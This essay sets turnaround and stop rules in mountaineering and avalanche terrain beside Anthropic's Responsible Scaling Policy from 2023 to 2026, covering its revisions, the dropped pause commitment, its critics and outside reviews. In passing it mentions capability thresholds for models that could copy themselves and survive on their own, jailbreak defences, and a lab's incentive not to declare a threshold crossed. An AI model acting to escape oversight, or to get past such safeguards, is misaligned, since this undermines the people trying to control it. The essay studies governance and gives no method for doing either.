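Heavy snow had begun around 22 July, and most teams had already gone home. David Klein, a Hungarian climber, had got within 50 to 70 vertical metres of the summit on 19 July and considered another attempt. He told National Geographic that after so much snow, climbers need to stay put through several days of good weather, because the snow "has to stick to the mountain or it has to slide down". He and his partner, Ian Overton, left on 25 July according to National Geographic, or four days before the avalanche according to Arnette.

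Klein went home even though he had spent a month at the mountain and had come closer to the top than Hansen did in 1995. On his climb to Camp 3, Overton had noticed a cornice (an overhanging lip of snow) and a heavy wall of snow above a loaded snowfield. *Karakorum 2026 Season Wrap Up* (Arnette, 2026) reports that Overton thought, "I hope this doesn't go." When Arnette asked him why the other teams went up on 30 July, Overton could not explain it.

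The cause of the avalanche is uncertain. ExplorersWeb's *What Happened on Broad Peak* suggests that a cornice or a serac (a tower of glacier ice) fell from a rib near Camp 3 and set it off, and that it was not a slab avalanche. This relies partly on a video from neighbouring K2, and Abid Baig, who took part in the search, doubts that the video shows the right avalanche. The cause affects how much waiting could have helped the teams. A few days of settled weather would probably have made a slab of new snow safer, but an ice tower can fall on any day.

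The motives of the dead climbers are even less certain. Everest Chronicle's *The Broad Peak tragedy and the cost of chasing greatness* quotes a 27 July post in which Purja wrote that Broad Peak "was never the plan". Climbing it would leave him one summit short of becoming the first person to climb all 14 peaks twice without bottled oxygen. Wang Zhong, a Chinese client, needed only Broad Peak and one other mountain to complete the 14. These goals fit Kayes's description, but they don't show what either man thought about the snow.

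Arnette (2026) asks whether a closing weather window, ambition or group momentum played any role. By momentum he means the thought, "If climbers this experienced are going, it must be okay." This would be a form of social proof, and the weather window a form of scarcity. The evidence for social proof from ski slopes is mixed. Arnette leaves both questions open, and nobody has yet published evidence that would answer them. Four teams on the same slope could have copied one another, or each could have read the same forecast and made the same decision independently.

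There is better evidence that the teams shared information poorly. Nobody raised the alarm for about ten hours, although people had seen an avalanche and the climbers were not answering their radios. Staff assumed the guides had switched the radios off to save power, and each operator was following only its own people. ExplorersWeb concludes that a faster search would not have saved anyone this time. But if the operators shared so little after the avalanche, a warning from one team before it may not have reached the others.

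### How a turnaround rule fails

When a turnaround time is vague, each climber has to interpret it, and those who badly want the summit will tend to choose the latest interpretation. Krakauer reached the top soon after 1 p.m., which was too late under one of Hall's two limits but in time under the other. The three climbers who turned back would have missed both, and Hansen went on long after both had passed. A single turnaround time would have been easier to obey and easier for a guide to quote to a client who objected.

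Even a precise limit needs someone who can enforce it. Hall and Fischer kept that authority for themselves but climbed towards the back of their parties, where they couldn't see who was still going up near the summit. Beidleman was near the summit but had neither a radio nor clear authority. A leader can solve this before the climb by telling every guide to turn clients around at the set time without asking permission.

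The leader may still make an exception. Hall had enforced a turnaround in 1995, and Hansen's disappointment seems to have made it harder for him to do so again. Enforcing a rule once can therefore make it harder to enforce the next time. Someone other than the leader should approve exceptions, ideally a person who is not on the mountain and has no client to disappoint. A chief executive who can waive an AI company's own pause threshold is in a similar position to Hall, although this comparison is an inference, not a finding from Everest.

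Turning back is harder for a leader when a rival party is still going up. If Hall had turned his clients around at 2 p.m. and Fischer's party had gone on to the summit and returned safely, future customers could have compared the two results and drawn the wrong conclusion. The leaders had already agreed on a date and shared the work on the ropes. Agreeing on a turnaround time for both parties would have put neither at a disadvantage, provided that each trusted the other to keep to it. Such an agreement would have been harder to reach on Broad Peak, where there were four operators and no overall leader.

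A clear, well-enforced rule can still measure the wrong thing. Nobody has reported what turnaround rules the four Broad Peak teams had, but the avalanche struck at about 9 in the morning, hours before any afternoon limit. Only a rule about the snow, such as waiting in camp for a fixed number of clear days after a storm, could have kept them off the slope. Even that might have failed if falling ice caused the avalanche.

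## Stop rules fixed in advance in avalanche terrain

Avalanche educators have written stop rules based on the forecast, the slope and visible warning signs instead of the time of day. A skier can apply some alone the evening before, using a map. Companies or governments impose others, which makes those rules harder for the person on the slope to set aside.

### Munter's reduction method

Until about 1990, before he devised the rule he is known for, Werner Munter taught skiers to cut a wedge out of the snow, test how easily it slid and decide from the score whether to go. According to Schweizer and colleagues, he dropped this rule in about 1992, after it had wrongly cleared slopes with fatal results. The test could mislead because snow can be strong where the skier digs and weak a few metres away.

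The replacement, the reduction method, needs no digging. In twelve years of tests on 650 wedges, as the University of Freiburg's *Lawinengefahr* describes, Munter had found that the number of weak slopes doubled with each danger level. He therefore gave Low a danger potential of 2, Moderate 4 and Considerable 8. A party earns reduction factors by giving up dangerous ground or by travelling more carefully, and it may go only if

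danger potential ÷ (reduction factors multiplied together) ≤ 1.

The factors below come from Munter (2001), in *Reduktionsmethode*.

| Kind of factor | What the party does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness | Keeps to slopes whose steepest part is 35–39° | 2 |
| Steepness | Keeps to slopes of about 35° at most | 3 |
| Steepness | Keeps to slopes whose steepest part is 30–34° | 4 |
| Aspect | Avoids slopes facing north-west to north-east | 2 |
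| Aspect | Avoids the whole northern half of the compass | 3 |
| Aspect | Avoids the aspects and elevations named as critical in the bulletin | 4 |
| Tracks | Keeps to slopes that people ski constantly | 2 |
| Group | Large group, spaced out | 2 |
| Group | Two to four people | 2 |
| Group | Two to four people, spaced out | 3 |

A party can take one factor each for steepness, aspect and group, plus the one for tracks. When the danger level is Considerable, it must have a steepness factor. The factors for aspect and tracks don't count in wet snow, and the aspect factors also don't count on days when every aspect is dangerous. When the level is High, Munter advises staying on ground below 30°.

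PowderGuide, a website for off-piste skiers, works through an example tour at danger level 3, Considerable. Three people want to ski a north-east-facing slope that is 34° at its steepest. They get 4 for steepness, nothing for aspect and 2 for being a small group, so the result is 8 ÷ (4 × 2) = 1, and the tour just passes.

Suppose the steepest part is 38°. The steepness factor falls to 2, the result becomes 8 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2, and the tour fails. Spacing out would lower the result only to 8 ÷ (2 × 3) = 1.33, which still fails. To ski something that steep, the group would have to find a slope facing another way.

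The arithmetic is easy, but people can still get the result they want by choosing which factors to count. PisteHors' *Avalanche Risk Reduction Methods* (2005) applies the method to a mountain in the French Alps that its author had already skied at Considerable danger. One route was steeper than 39° and failed at once. A variant of 35–39° passed at 8/9, but only because the author had counted a factor of 3 for aspect. A reader pointed out that Munter's rules disallowed that factor because the bulletin had warned of slides on all aspects. With the steepness factor of 2, which the author had left out, and 3 for a small, spaced group, the result is 1.33, which fails.

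Munter meant the calculation to be part of a wider routine called 3×3, in which the party assesses conditions, terrain and people three times: at home, on arrival and at the slope. He guessed that these checks would catch 60%, 75% and 90% of dangerous situations, so that together they would miss 1% (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1). That figure holds only if the checks fail independently, but the same people, wanting the same slope, carry out all three.

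### Counting warning signs

The obvious-clues method turns McCammon's seven hazard signs into a checklist. The user counts the signs present and stays off the slope if there are more than four. In 2006 McCammon and Pascal Hägeli, an avalanche researcher in Canada, put the checklist on a pocket card called the Avaluator. Canada had wanted a tool of its own since the winter of 2002–03, when avalanches killed 29 people there.

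*Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context* (Uttl, McDouall and colleagues, 2012) compares this list with similar tools. The second Avaluator, from 2010, kept the seven signs, added others such as slope steepness, slope shape and any long-lasting weak layer, and set a limit of six points. The Swiss NivoTest has 25 weighted items, including an unfit companion and missing rescue equipment.

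A plain count gives every sign the same weight, so a High danger rating adds one point, as a gully does, and can't stop a party by itself. According to the public record, the party at Castle Peak had two or three of the seven signs and would have passed. The first Avaluator also had a planning chart that plotted the danger rating against the seriousness of the terrain, and a party using it would have been advised against a complex route at High.

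The choice of card also matters, because a skier who owned several could usually find one that permitted the trip. When Uttl and colleagues applied the tools to more than 1,000 accidents, the go or no-go advice from the two versions of the Avaluator correlated at only 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement). The simplified version of Munter's method for beginners, which uses only danger level and steepness, correlated with the original Avaluator at 0.14.

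### The run list

Helicopter-skiing guides choose slopes all day, in a hurry, with paying clients beside them. Their companies move much of this choice to a morning meeting, where the guides review the weather, the snowpack and recent avalanches, then mark each run on a standing list as open or closed. *Development of operational decision support tools for mechanized ski guiding* (Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues, 2025) says guides finish this coding before heading into the field. Later in the day a guide can turn down an open run after seeing it, but nobody reopens a closed one until the next meeting, so new information can only make the day's plan more cautious.

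Companies make their own rules about who can close a run. *The people problem*, a Pique Newsmagazine article about an expert panel in Whistler, lists "allowing any one person to have a veto that all will respect" among the habits of avalanche professionals. This describes professional teams in general, not a particular helicopter company's written procedure.

Giving every guide a veto catches more danger but also produces more false stops. Suppose each of four guides would spot a dangerous run 60% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 5% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one objects to a dangerous run 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴) and to a safe run 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Real guides have read the same forecast and listened to the same senior colleague, so both figures would be lower. A company with a hundred runs loses little by closing a safe one, because the clients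 can ski somewhere else.

### School groups after Connaught Creek

On 1 February 2003 a natural avalanche hit 17 people on a school ski trip up Connaught Creek, in Glacier National Park, British Columbia, killing seven students. Parks Canada afterwards classified terrain in its mountain parks as simple, challenging or complex, and restricted custodial groups, its term for institutional parties that include minors without their parents. These groups may not enter complex terrain and need a certified guide in challenging terrain.

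A teacher can't waive this rule because the weather is good. Parks Canada has classified the terrain in advance, so no one has to recognise a runout zone in a blizzard. As a result, schools lose many trips that would have been safe. Adults might reject such a restriction for themselves, but these students neither chose the slope nor had the training to judge it. Fatal school trips were so rare before 2003 that a count of later deaths could hardly show whether the restriction works.

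### What the rules would have prevented, and at what price

*Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States* (McCammon and Hägeli, 2004) tested the obvious clues method against four European decision tools on 33 years of accidents. Each was scored on accidents prevented, terrain left open and ease of use, and obvious clues scored best in the most cases. The party's training made little difference to how well the tools worked. Most did poorly at Low and Moderate danger, where about a fifth of the accidents happened.

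The main result, that obvious clues would have prevented 77% of accidents, has not held up well. Uttl and colleagues objected that the comparison dropped every accident whose report didn't mention a relevant item, which left 252 of 751 accidents for obvious clues and only 115 for the NivoTest. They argued that a sign missing from a report was usually absent, and on that assumption the figure falls to 14%. Investigators do tend to record a cracking slope and not the lack of one, but they also miss things. The true figure for obvious clues is probably somewhere between 14% and 77%.

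A prevention figure is also nearly useless unless we know how many safe tours the rule would cancel. Uttl and two co-authors had illustrated this with a mock rule of tossing seven coins and staying home if more than four land heads. This happens 29 times in 128, so the rule would "prevent" about 23% of accidents and cancel the same share of safe tours. In the 2012 analysis, Munter's beginner method would have prevented 75% of accidents, but Uttl and colleagues thought it would keep Canadians out of avalanche terrain for most of the winter.

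McCammon and Hägeli could not calculate the share of tours each tool would have forbidden, because they had no records of ordinary tours. Twenty years later, *Improving Avalanche Risk Assessment for Backcountry Ski Tours* (Degraeuwe, Schmudlach and colleagues, 2024) used GPS tracks from 8,558 Swiss tours and data on 1,250 accidents. It compared Munter's method with the graphical method, a simpler chart of danger level against steepness, and with two statistical methods, QRM and its own SLABS. The percentages below are for avalanche terrain only.

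| Method | Lenient limit: travel forbidden | Lenient limit: accidents prevented | Strict limit: travel forbidden | Strict limit: accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munter's reduction method | 9% | 44% | 41% | 85% |
| Graphical method | 11% | 63% | 29% | 87% |
| QRM | 10% | 63% | 26% | 84% |
| SLABS | 9% | 62% | 20% | 83% |

For Munter's method, the lenient limit is his published one, applied to a small group that spaces out. The strict limit amounts to refusing the group its factor of 3. Allowing that factor lowers the share of accidents prevented from 85% to 44%, and a party grants it to itself by promising to behave a certain way. Spacing does have a benefit the table doesn't count, since it leaves people on the surface to dig. A frontier lab that may proceed once it has judged its own safeguards adequate is giving itself a similar allowance. This comparison is an inference,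 and nobody has measured the size of such an allowance at a lab.

Munter had expected more, estimating in 2001 that his method would have ruled out the tours of over 70% of avalanche victims. He also thought that a looser set of upper limits would prevent about 40% of deaths while requiring a German tour operator's clients to give up only 1% of their planned tours. He thought the best method was the one that best balanced risk against what people give up, not the one with the fewest accidents.

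The Swiss data allow a rough estimate of that balance. Degraeuwe and colleagues think their tracks cover about 1 in 2,000 Swiss tours over twenty winters, which implies about 17 million tours. Across all terrain, SLABS at its lenient limit forbids 4% of travel and prevents 60% of accidents. If 4% of travel means 4% of tours, skiers would give up about 900 tours for each accident prevented, so about 999 in every 1,000 stops would be false alarms. The strict limit forbids 9% of travel and prevents 80% of accidents. Skiers would give up about 3,400 more tours for each additional accident prevented, because the lenient limit already rules out the worst slopes.

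These numbers are crude. A rule that forbids one steep section may make a party give up the whole tour or just take a detour, and many minor accidents never reach the database. An accident here means that a slide caught someone, whether or not anyone died. Gruber's *Decision Making in Avalanche Terrain* reports that avalanches in Switzerland killed an average of 26 people a year from 1980 to 1999 and caught about 90 others who survived, so the number of tours given up per life saved would be several times the number per accident avoided. Many skiers would balk at giving up that many tours, although they would often take a gentler tour instead of staying home.

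### Do people follow the rules, and do fewer die?

When the avalanche danger level rises, Swiss skiers respond mostly by going out less. Winkler, Techel and Schmudlach (2022) examined 7,000 GPS tracks and 784 accidents in *Lawinenrisiko auf Skitouren*. When the level was Considerable, people made fewer and shorter tours and spent more of each one outside avalanche terrain, and when it was High, almost nobody went.

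Among those who did enter avalanche terrain, the median slope angle fell by only 0.7° per danger level. Even at Considerable danger, the steepest 100 metres of a tour had a median angle of 37°, so at least half of those tours broke the 35° limit in Munter's beginner method. Many of these skiers probably never meant to follow the method, but a rule can't do much for people who treat it as optional.

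The risk at a given point in avalanche terrain roughly quadrupled from one danger level to the next, whereas Munter had assumed it doubled. Between Low and Considerable it rose 17-fold, while his danger potential rises only fourfold. If his reduction factors are right, a tour that just passes his test at Considerable is about four times as risky as one that just passes at Low. Winkler and colleagues don't think skiers should aim for equal risk every day, since that would rule out most touring at Moderate. They leave the acceptable level of risk to the individual.

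No one knows whether any of these tools has saved lives. In *Avalanche risk recalculated*, the Swiss avalanche institute SLF calls reduction methods useful for planning tours, but that doesn't show that they reduce deaths. Uttl and others reported in 2009 that accidents in Canada had not declined after the Avaluator came out. This is weak evidence against the card, because more people may have been skiing and many may never have used it. St. Clair and Haegeli (2023) argue that death counts are a poor guide to which safety products work and why. A proper trial would have to give a rule to some parties and not others, and at Swiss accident rates it would take an enormous number of tours to see enough accidents.

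Gruber notes that people may trust a rule less after watching others ski the forbidden slope safely.

He also retells a story from an avalanche workshop. The instructor had deliberately picked a goal that was out of reach in very unstable snow. At the last safe spot, the group ate lunch and discussed in detail the signs that the slope was dangerous. Then everyone except the instructor put their packs back on and continued uphill. When the last person in line turned and asked if he was coming, he answered, "hell no". The students had just discussed the danger, but they had not agreed beforehand to end the climb at lunch.

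### The case for judgement

Schweizer and colleagues prefer an approach based mainly on knowledge of snow and terrain. Most fixed rules start from the danger rating, which covers a region rather than the slope in front of the party. Most also ignore consequences, so a short slope with a gentle runout scores the same as one above a cliff. Shooting cracks raise the odds of an avalanche about fourfold, roughly as much as a one-level rise in the danger rating, but a party using only the map and the bulletin would not count them. Schweizer and colleagues add that amateurs rate such signs about as well as experts do, so judgement need not be limited to professionals.

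Munter's abandoned wedge test supports part of this argument. It was a fixed rule with a clear threshold, but some people who relied on it died because it measured the wrong thing.

Experts also misjudge single slopes, and their errors were a reason for inventing the reduction method, according to the German Alpine Club's magazine Panorama (2020). Winkler and colleagues note that the accidents in their data involved everyone from novices to experts, and that presumably none of them expected the slope to slide. Nobody has tested how much on-the-spot judgement adds, although Winkler and colleagues have no doubt that it helps.

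They propose starting with the statistical risk and adjusting it for what the party sees, with larger adjustments when the evidence is clearer. On a very steep slope in the most affected zone at Considerable danger, a skier would need good reasons to go. Professionals already work in much the same way. In a study of Canadian avalanche experts, Adams (2005) found that they combined rules, analysis and intuition.

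Degraeuwe and colleagues say outright that observations on site can tip the decision towards either continuing or turning back. For a skilled observer with no stake in the answer, this must be better than ignoring the evidence, but a party that badly wants to ski the slope can treat a few old tracks as a good reason to continue. The run list keeps most of the benefit of judgement and removes this temptation, because guides use all their knowledge in the morning and can afterwards adjust only towards caution. The list will sometimes keep a run closed after the snow has settled, but a company with other runs loses little when that happens.

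### Limits set in advance in the laboratory

Researchers can't randomly assign stop rules to people on loaded slopes, but psychologists have run a similar experiment on spending decisions. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students play managers at a beer company. Each student chose one of two products for extra marketing money, learned that it had done badly, and then divided a further sum between the two. People in this position tend to favour the product they first backed. The tendency was weaker when the exercise included minimum targets, set in advance, that would trigger a change of policy if missed.

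Making failure less threatening to managers also helped, as did judging them on how they had decided instead of on the result. The exercise ended with the second allocation, so it can't show whether moving the money was the right choice. It does suggest that a limit can influence people even when nobody enforces it, at least when only an imaginary company's money is at stake.

Chip Heath's 1995 paper *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* reports an experiment with real money in which people stopped spending when they had a clear budget. They overspent mainly when they had set no budget or when their spending was hard to track.

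A spending limit can keep people from putting more money into a failing project, but it can also make them stop too early. Heath found that people tend to set the budget at the total benefit they expect, then count everything already spent against it. Suppose a project will pay $100 once finished, and someone has spent $60 and needs to spend another $50. The total would be $110, so a person with a $100 budget quits. But the $60 is gone either way, and by quitting, the person gives up the chance to spend $50 and get $100, a gain of $50.

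The budget fails here because it counts what people have already used rather than what lies ahead. A turnaround time on Everest also counts hours already used, but those hours determine how much oxygen and daylight remain for the descent. Munter's sum leaves out past effort, so a party that has climbed for five hours gets the same result as one still in the car park.

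## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a rule, set in advance, for when to stop. In September 2023 the company promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It has revised the policy eight times since, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

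### The promise of 2023

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to Anthropic's models at the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about such models.

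Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time, with one exception for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the policy's example, in which a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. In that case Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions.

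The policy also had a safety margin. Anthropic was to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the threshold. A model that passed one test should therefore not have been able to reach the threshold before the next. A climbing party leaves a similar margin when it picks a turnaround time with an hour of daylight to spare.

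### Three revisions before the first hard case

In October 2024, version 2.0 widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act. The 2023 exception had applied only when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe.

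The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists other changes from that October. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made these abilities a "checkpoint" that would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates, because the science of testing could not support a precise number. One of the intervals between full assessments grew from three months to six.

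Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required itself to argue that each model was still far enough from the thresholds. If it could not make that argument, it had to act as though the model might have crossed one.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic can now define those tests later, much as a climbing party might wait until it is higher up the mountain to choose its turnaround time.

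Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, had the most awkward timing of the revisions. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

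Anthropic's reason was that the main danger from such a model came from jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would more probably get it that way than from one of the few employees able to steal the weights. That may well be right. But Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that some people had believed Anthropic was aiming to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. If those people had read the old standard correctly, the company would have had to delay the model or release it in breach of the policy. Outsiders who saw only the dates could not tell whether Anthropic had made a considered judgement about security or missed a deadline.

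### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this language in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

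The unconditional part of the new policy keeps the ASL-3 protections in place. The policy now only recommends security strong enough to resist a state-backed thief, which the old policy had reserved for ASL-4. It also only recommends that a developer argue convincingly that its most capable models will not cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One is a risk report, which it must publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must cover its released models and some internal ones, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,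 must also approve.

The other document is a roadmap of non-binding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, on which Anthropic grades itself in public. One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a target date of 1 January 2027 and marks the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. So a public goal with no penalty for missing it can produce work on time, at least when the goal is an engineering project that doesn't require the company to stop anything.

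Appendix A of the policy contains what is left of the pause commitment. All of its scenarios except the last, which is more general, apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment until it can | Go on delaying once it no longer believes its lead is significant |
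| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it does | Delay on this ground if even one of those competitors is careless |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it | Delay |

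Suppose Anthropic and one rival both build a highly capable model, and the rival has weak safeguards. People who worry about AI fear this kind of race most, but none of the three scenarios requires Anthropic to delay, because it has no lead, its competitors are not all careful, and the rival's safeguards are not worth copying.

Each scenario also applies only if there is clear or strong evidence for it, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information about its rivals to know whether one applies. The company is now free to continue when it is unsure about its rivals, whereas version 2.0 required it to add safeguards when it was unsure about a model.

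Anthropic is also free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover. Version 3.1 made this clear in April 2026, and the current text says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But being free to stop is different from committing in advance to stop. Rob Hall was free to turn round at any moment on Everest in 1996, and he did not do so in time.

### Why Anthropic changed the rule

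Anthropic's main reason is the danger of pausing alone. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a lab that stops removes only its own share. If the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

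The argument holds only if rivals would keep going, their safeguards would be worse, and the pause itself would not change their minds or a government's. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and was speaking for himself, focuses on how a pause would affect other people. He describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a lab that stopped alone in the grey zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm, and might find it harder to be taken seriously later. He does not rule out that a lone pause could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want to promise one in advance.

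Another reason concerns honesty. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have called for protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it amounted to a pause. Everyone who had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold would therefore know the consequences of saying yes. Karnofsky felt this was distorting the company's risk assessments. Williams and Freund said more directly that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

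Skiers using Munter's reduction method face the same temptation when they choose which factors to count. One remedy is to reduce what people lose by answering honestly, and Anthropic chose this one. It could instead have left the loss in place and given the judgement to somebody who wouldn't bear it. Version 3.0 takes only a small step in that direction. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version, but the reviewer can't overrule the company.

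Anthropic also found that thresholds written years ahead were hard to use. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials with participants took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The higher safety levels had a similar problem. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that calls the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

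By Karnofsky's own account, the old policy worked at least once. He believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like it. Dozens of decisions across different departments had to go the right way, and the approaching requirement made people with other priorities cooperate. He saw no such urgency about ASL-4, because the targets were so remote that staff could only make long-shot attempts or improve security bit by bit and hope. This suggests that a pause threshold motivates people much more when they think they can meet it with effort.

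### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Williams and Freund at first opposed version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies going ahead will attract less notice. They also think a real pause would have been a credible signal that could have influenced governments, which Karnofsky doubts. Nobody has tried such a pause, so there is no evidence either way.

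But they doubt that Anthropic would have paused, which is why they end up closer to its position. They see three options: keep the promise and really stop, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. They prefer that Anthropic drop the promise openly, but they list several things it could still have promised without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a set capability.

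Williams and Freund argue that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Karnofsky answers that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely. He also writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the policy, where Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" for the change. The difference matters because a company that believes it faces a coordination problem should want an agreement with its rivals, like the one Hall and Fischer could have made about their turnaround time.

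The two GovAI researchers also object that Anthropic still evaluates its own work. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, partly addresses this criticism. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust order an outside review and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is less trusting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects that if a model crosses a lab's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He wants labs to honour their thresholds even then. He also expects them to be cautious about a model that is obviously dangerous but stays under the threshold. His complaint is that the written threshold would no longer determine what a lab does.

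Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had rejected the whole approach before the first policy existed. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If he is right, a pause by one company would have achieved far too little, and so would risk reports and roadmaps. Anthropic comes close to his position in saying that its stronger recommendations would work best if outside bodies governed every frontier developer, but the two disagree about what a lab should do until then.

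Karnofsky responds to the charge that Anthropic broke faith by saying that the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might, especially if rivals made no similar commitments. He admits that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he says Anthropic is responsible for that. He writes that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and he wants people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that a change is bad.

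That would be a reasonable standard for most company policies. It suits a precommitment less well, because a precommitment is meant to hold even when there seem to be excellent reasons to drop it. When the evidence for a revision is confidential, outsiders can't weigh the reasons for it, and a presumption against loosening the commitment is one of the few protections they have.

### Rewording the threshold for automated AI research

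The threshold Anthropic has rewritten most is the point at which AI speeds up the development of better AI so much that dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive very quickly.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: doing all the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress |
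| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Revised again, in ways Anthropic called mostly clarifying but partly substantive |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace of progress that automation plausibly explains and that seems likely to speed up further |

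In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold, along with the duty to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold was roughly the higher of the previous two.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would therefore need an 81-fold gain (nine times nine), not an 18-fold one. The company compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

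In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools double it again, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though the tools have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. It reasons that a steady trend gives no particular cause to expect runaway progress, which the threshold is meant to catch. This is defensible, though the company would by then depend on AI for half its progress, and the slowing factors might not last.

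METR, the evaluation organisation, has reviewed Anthropic's case twice. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered the February 2026 report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

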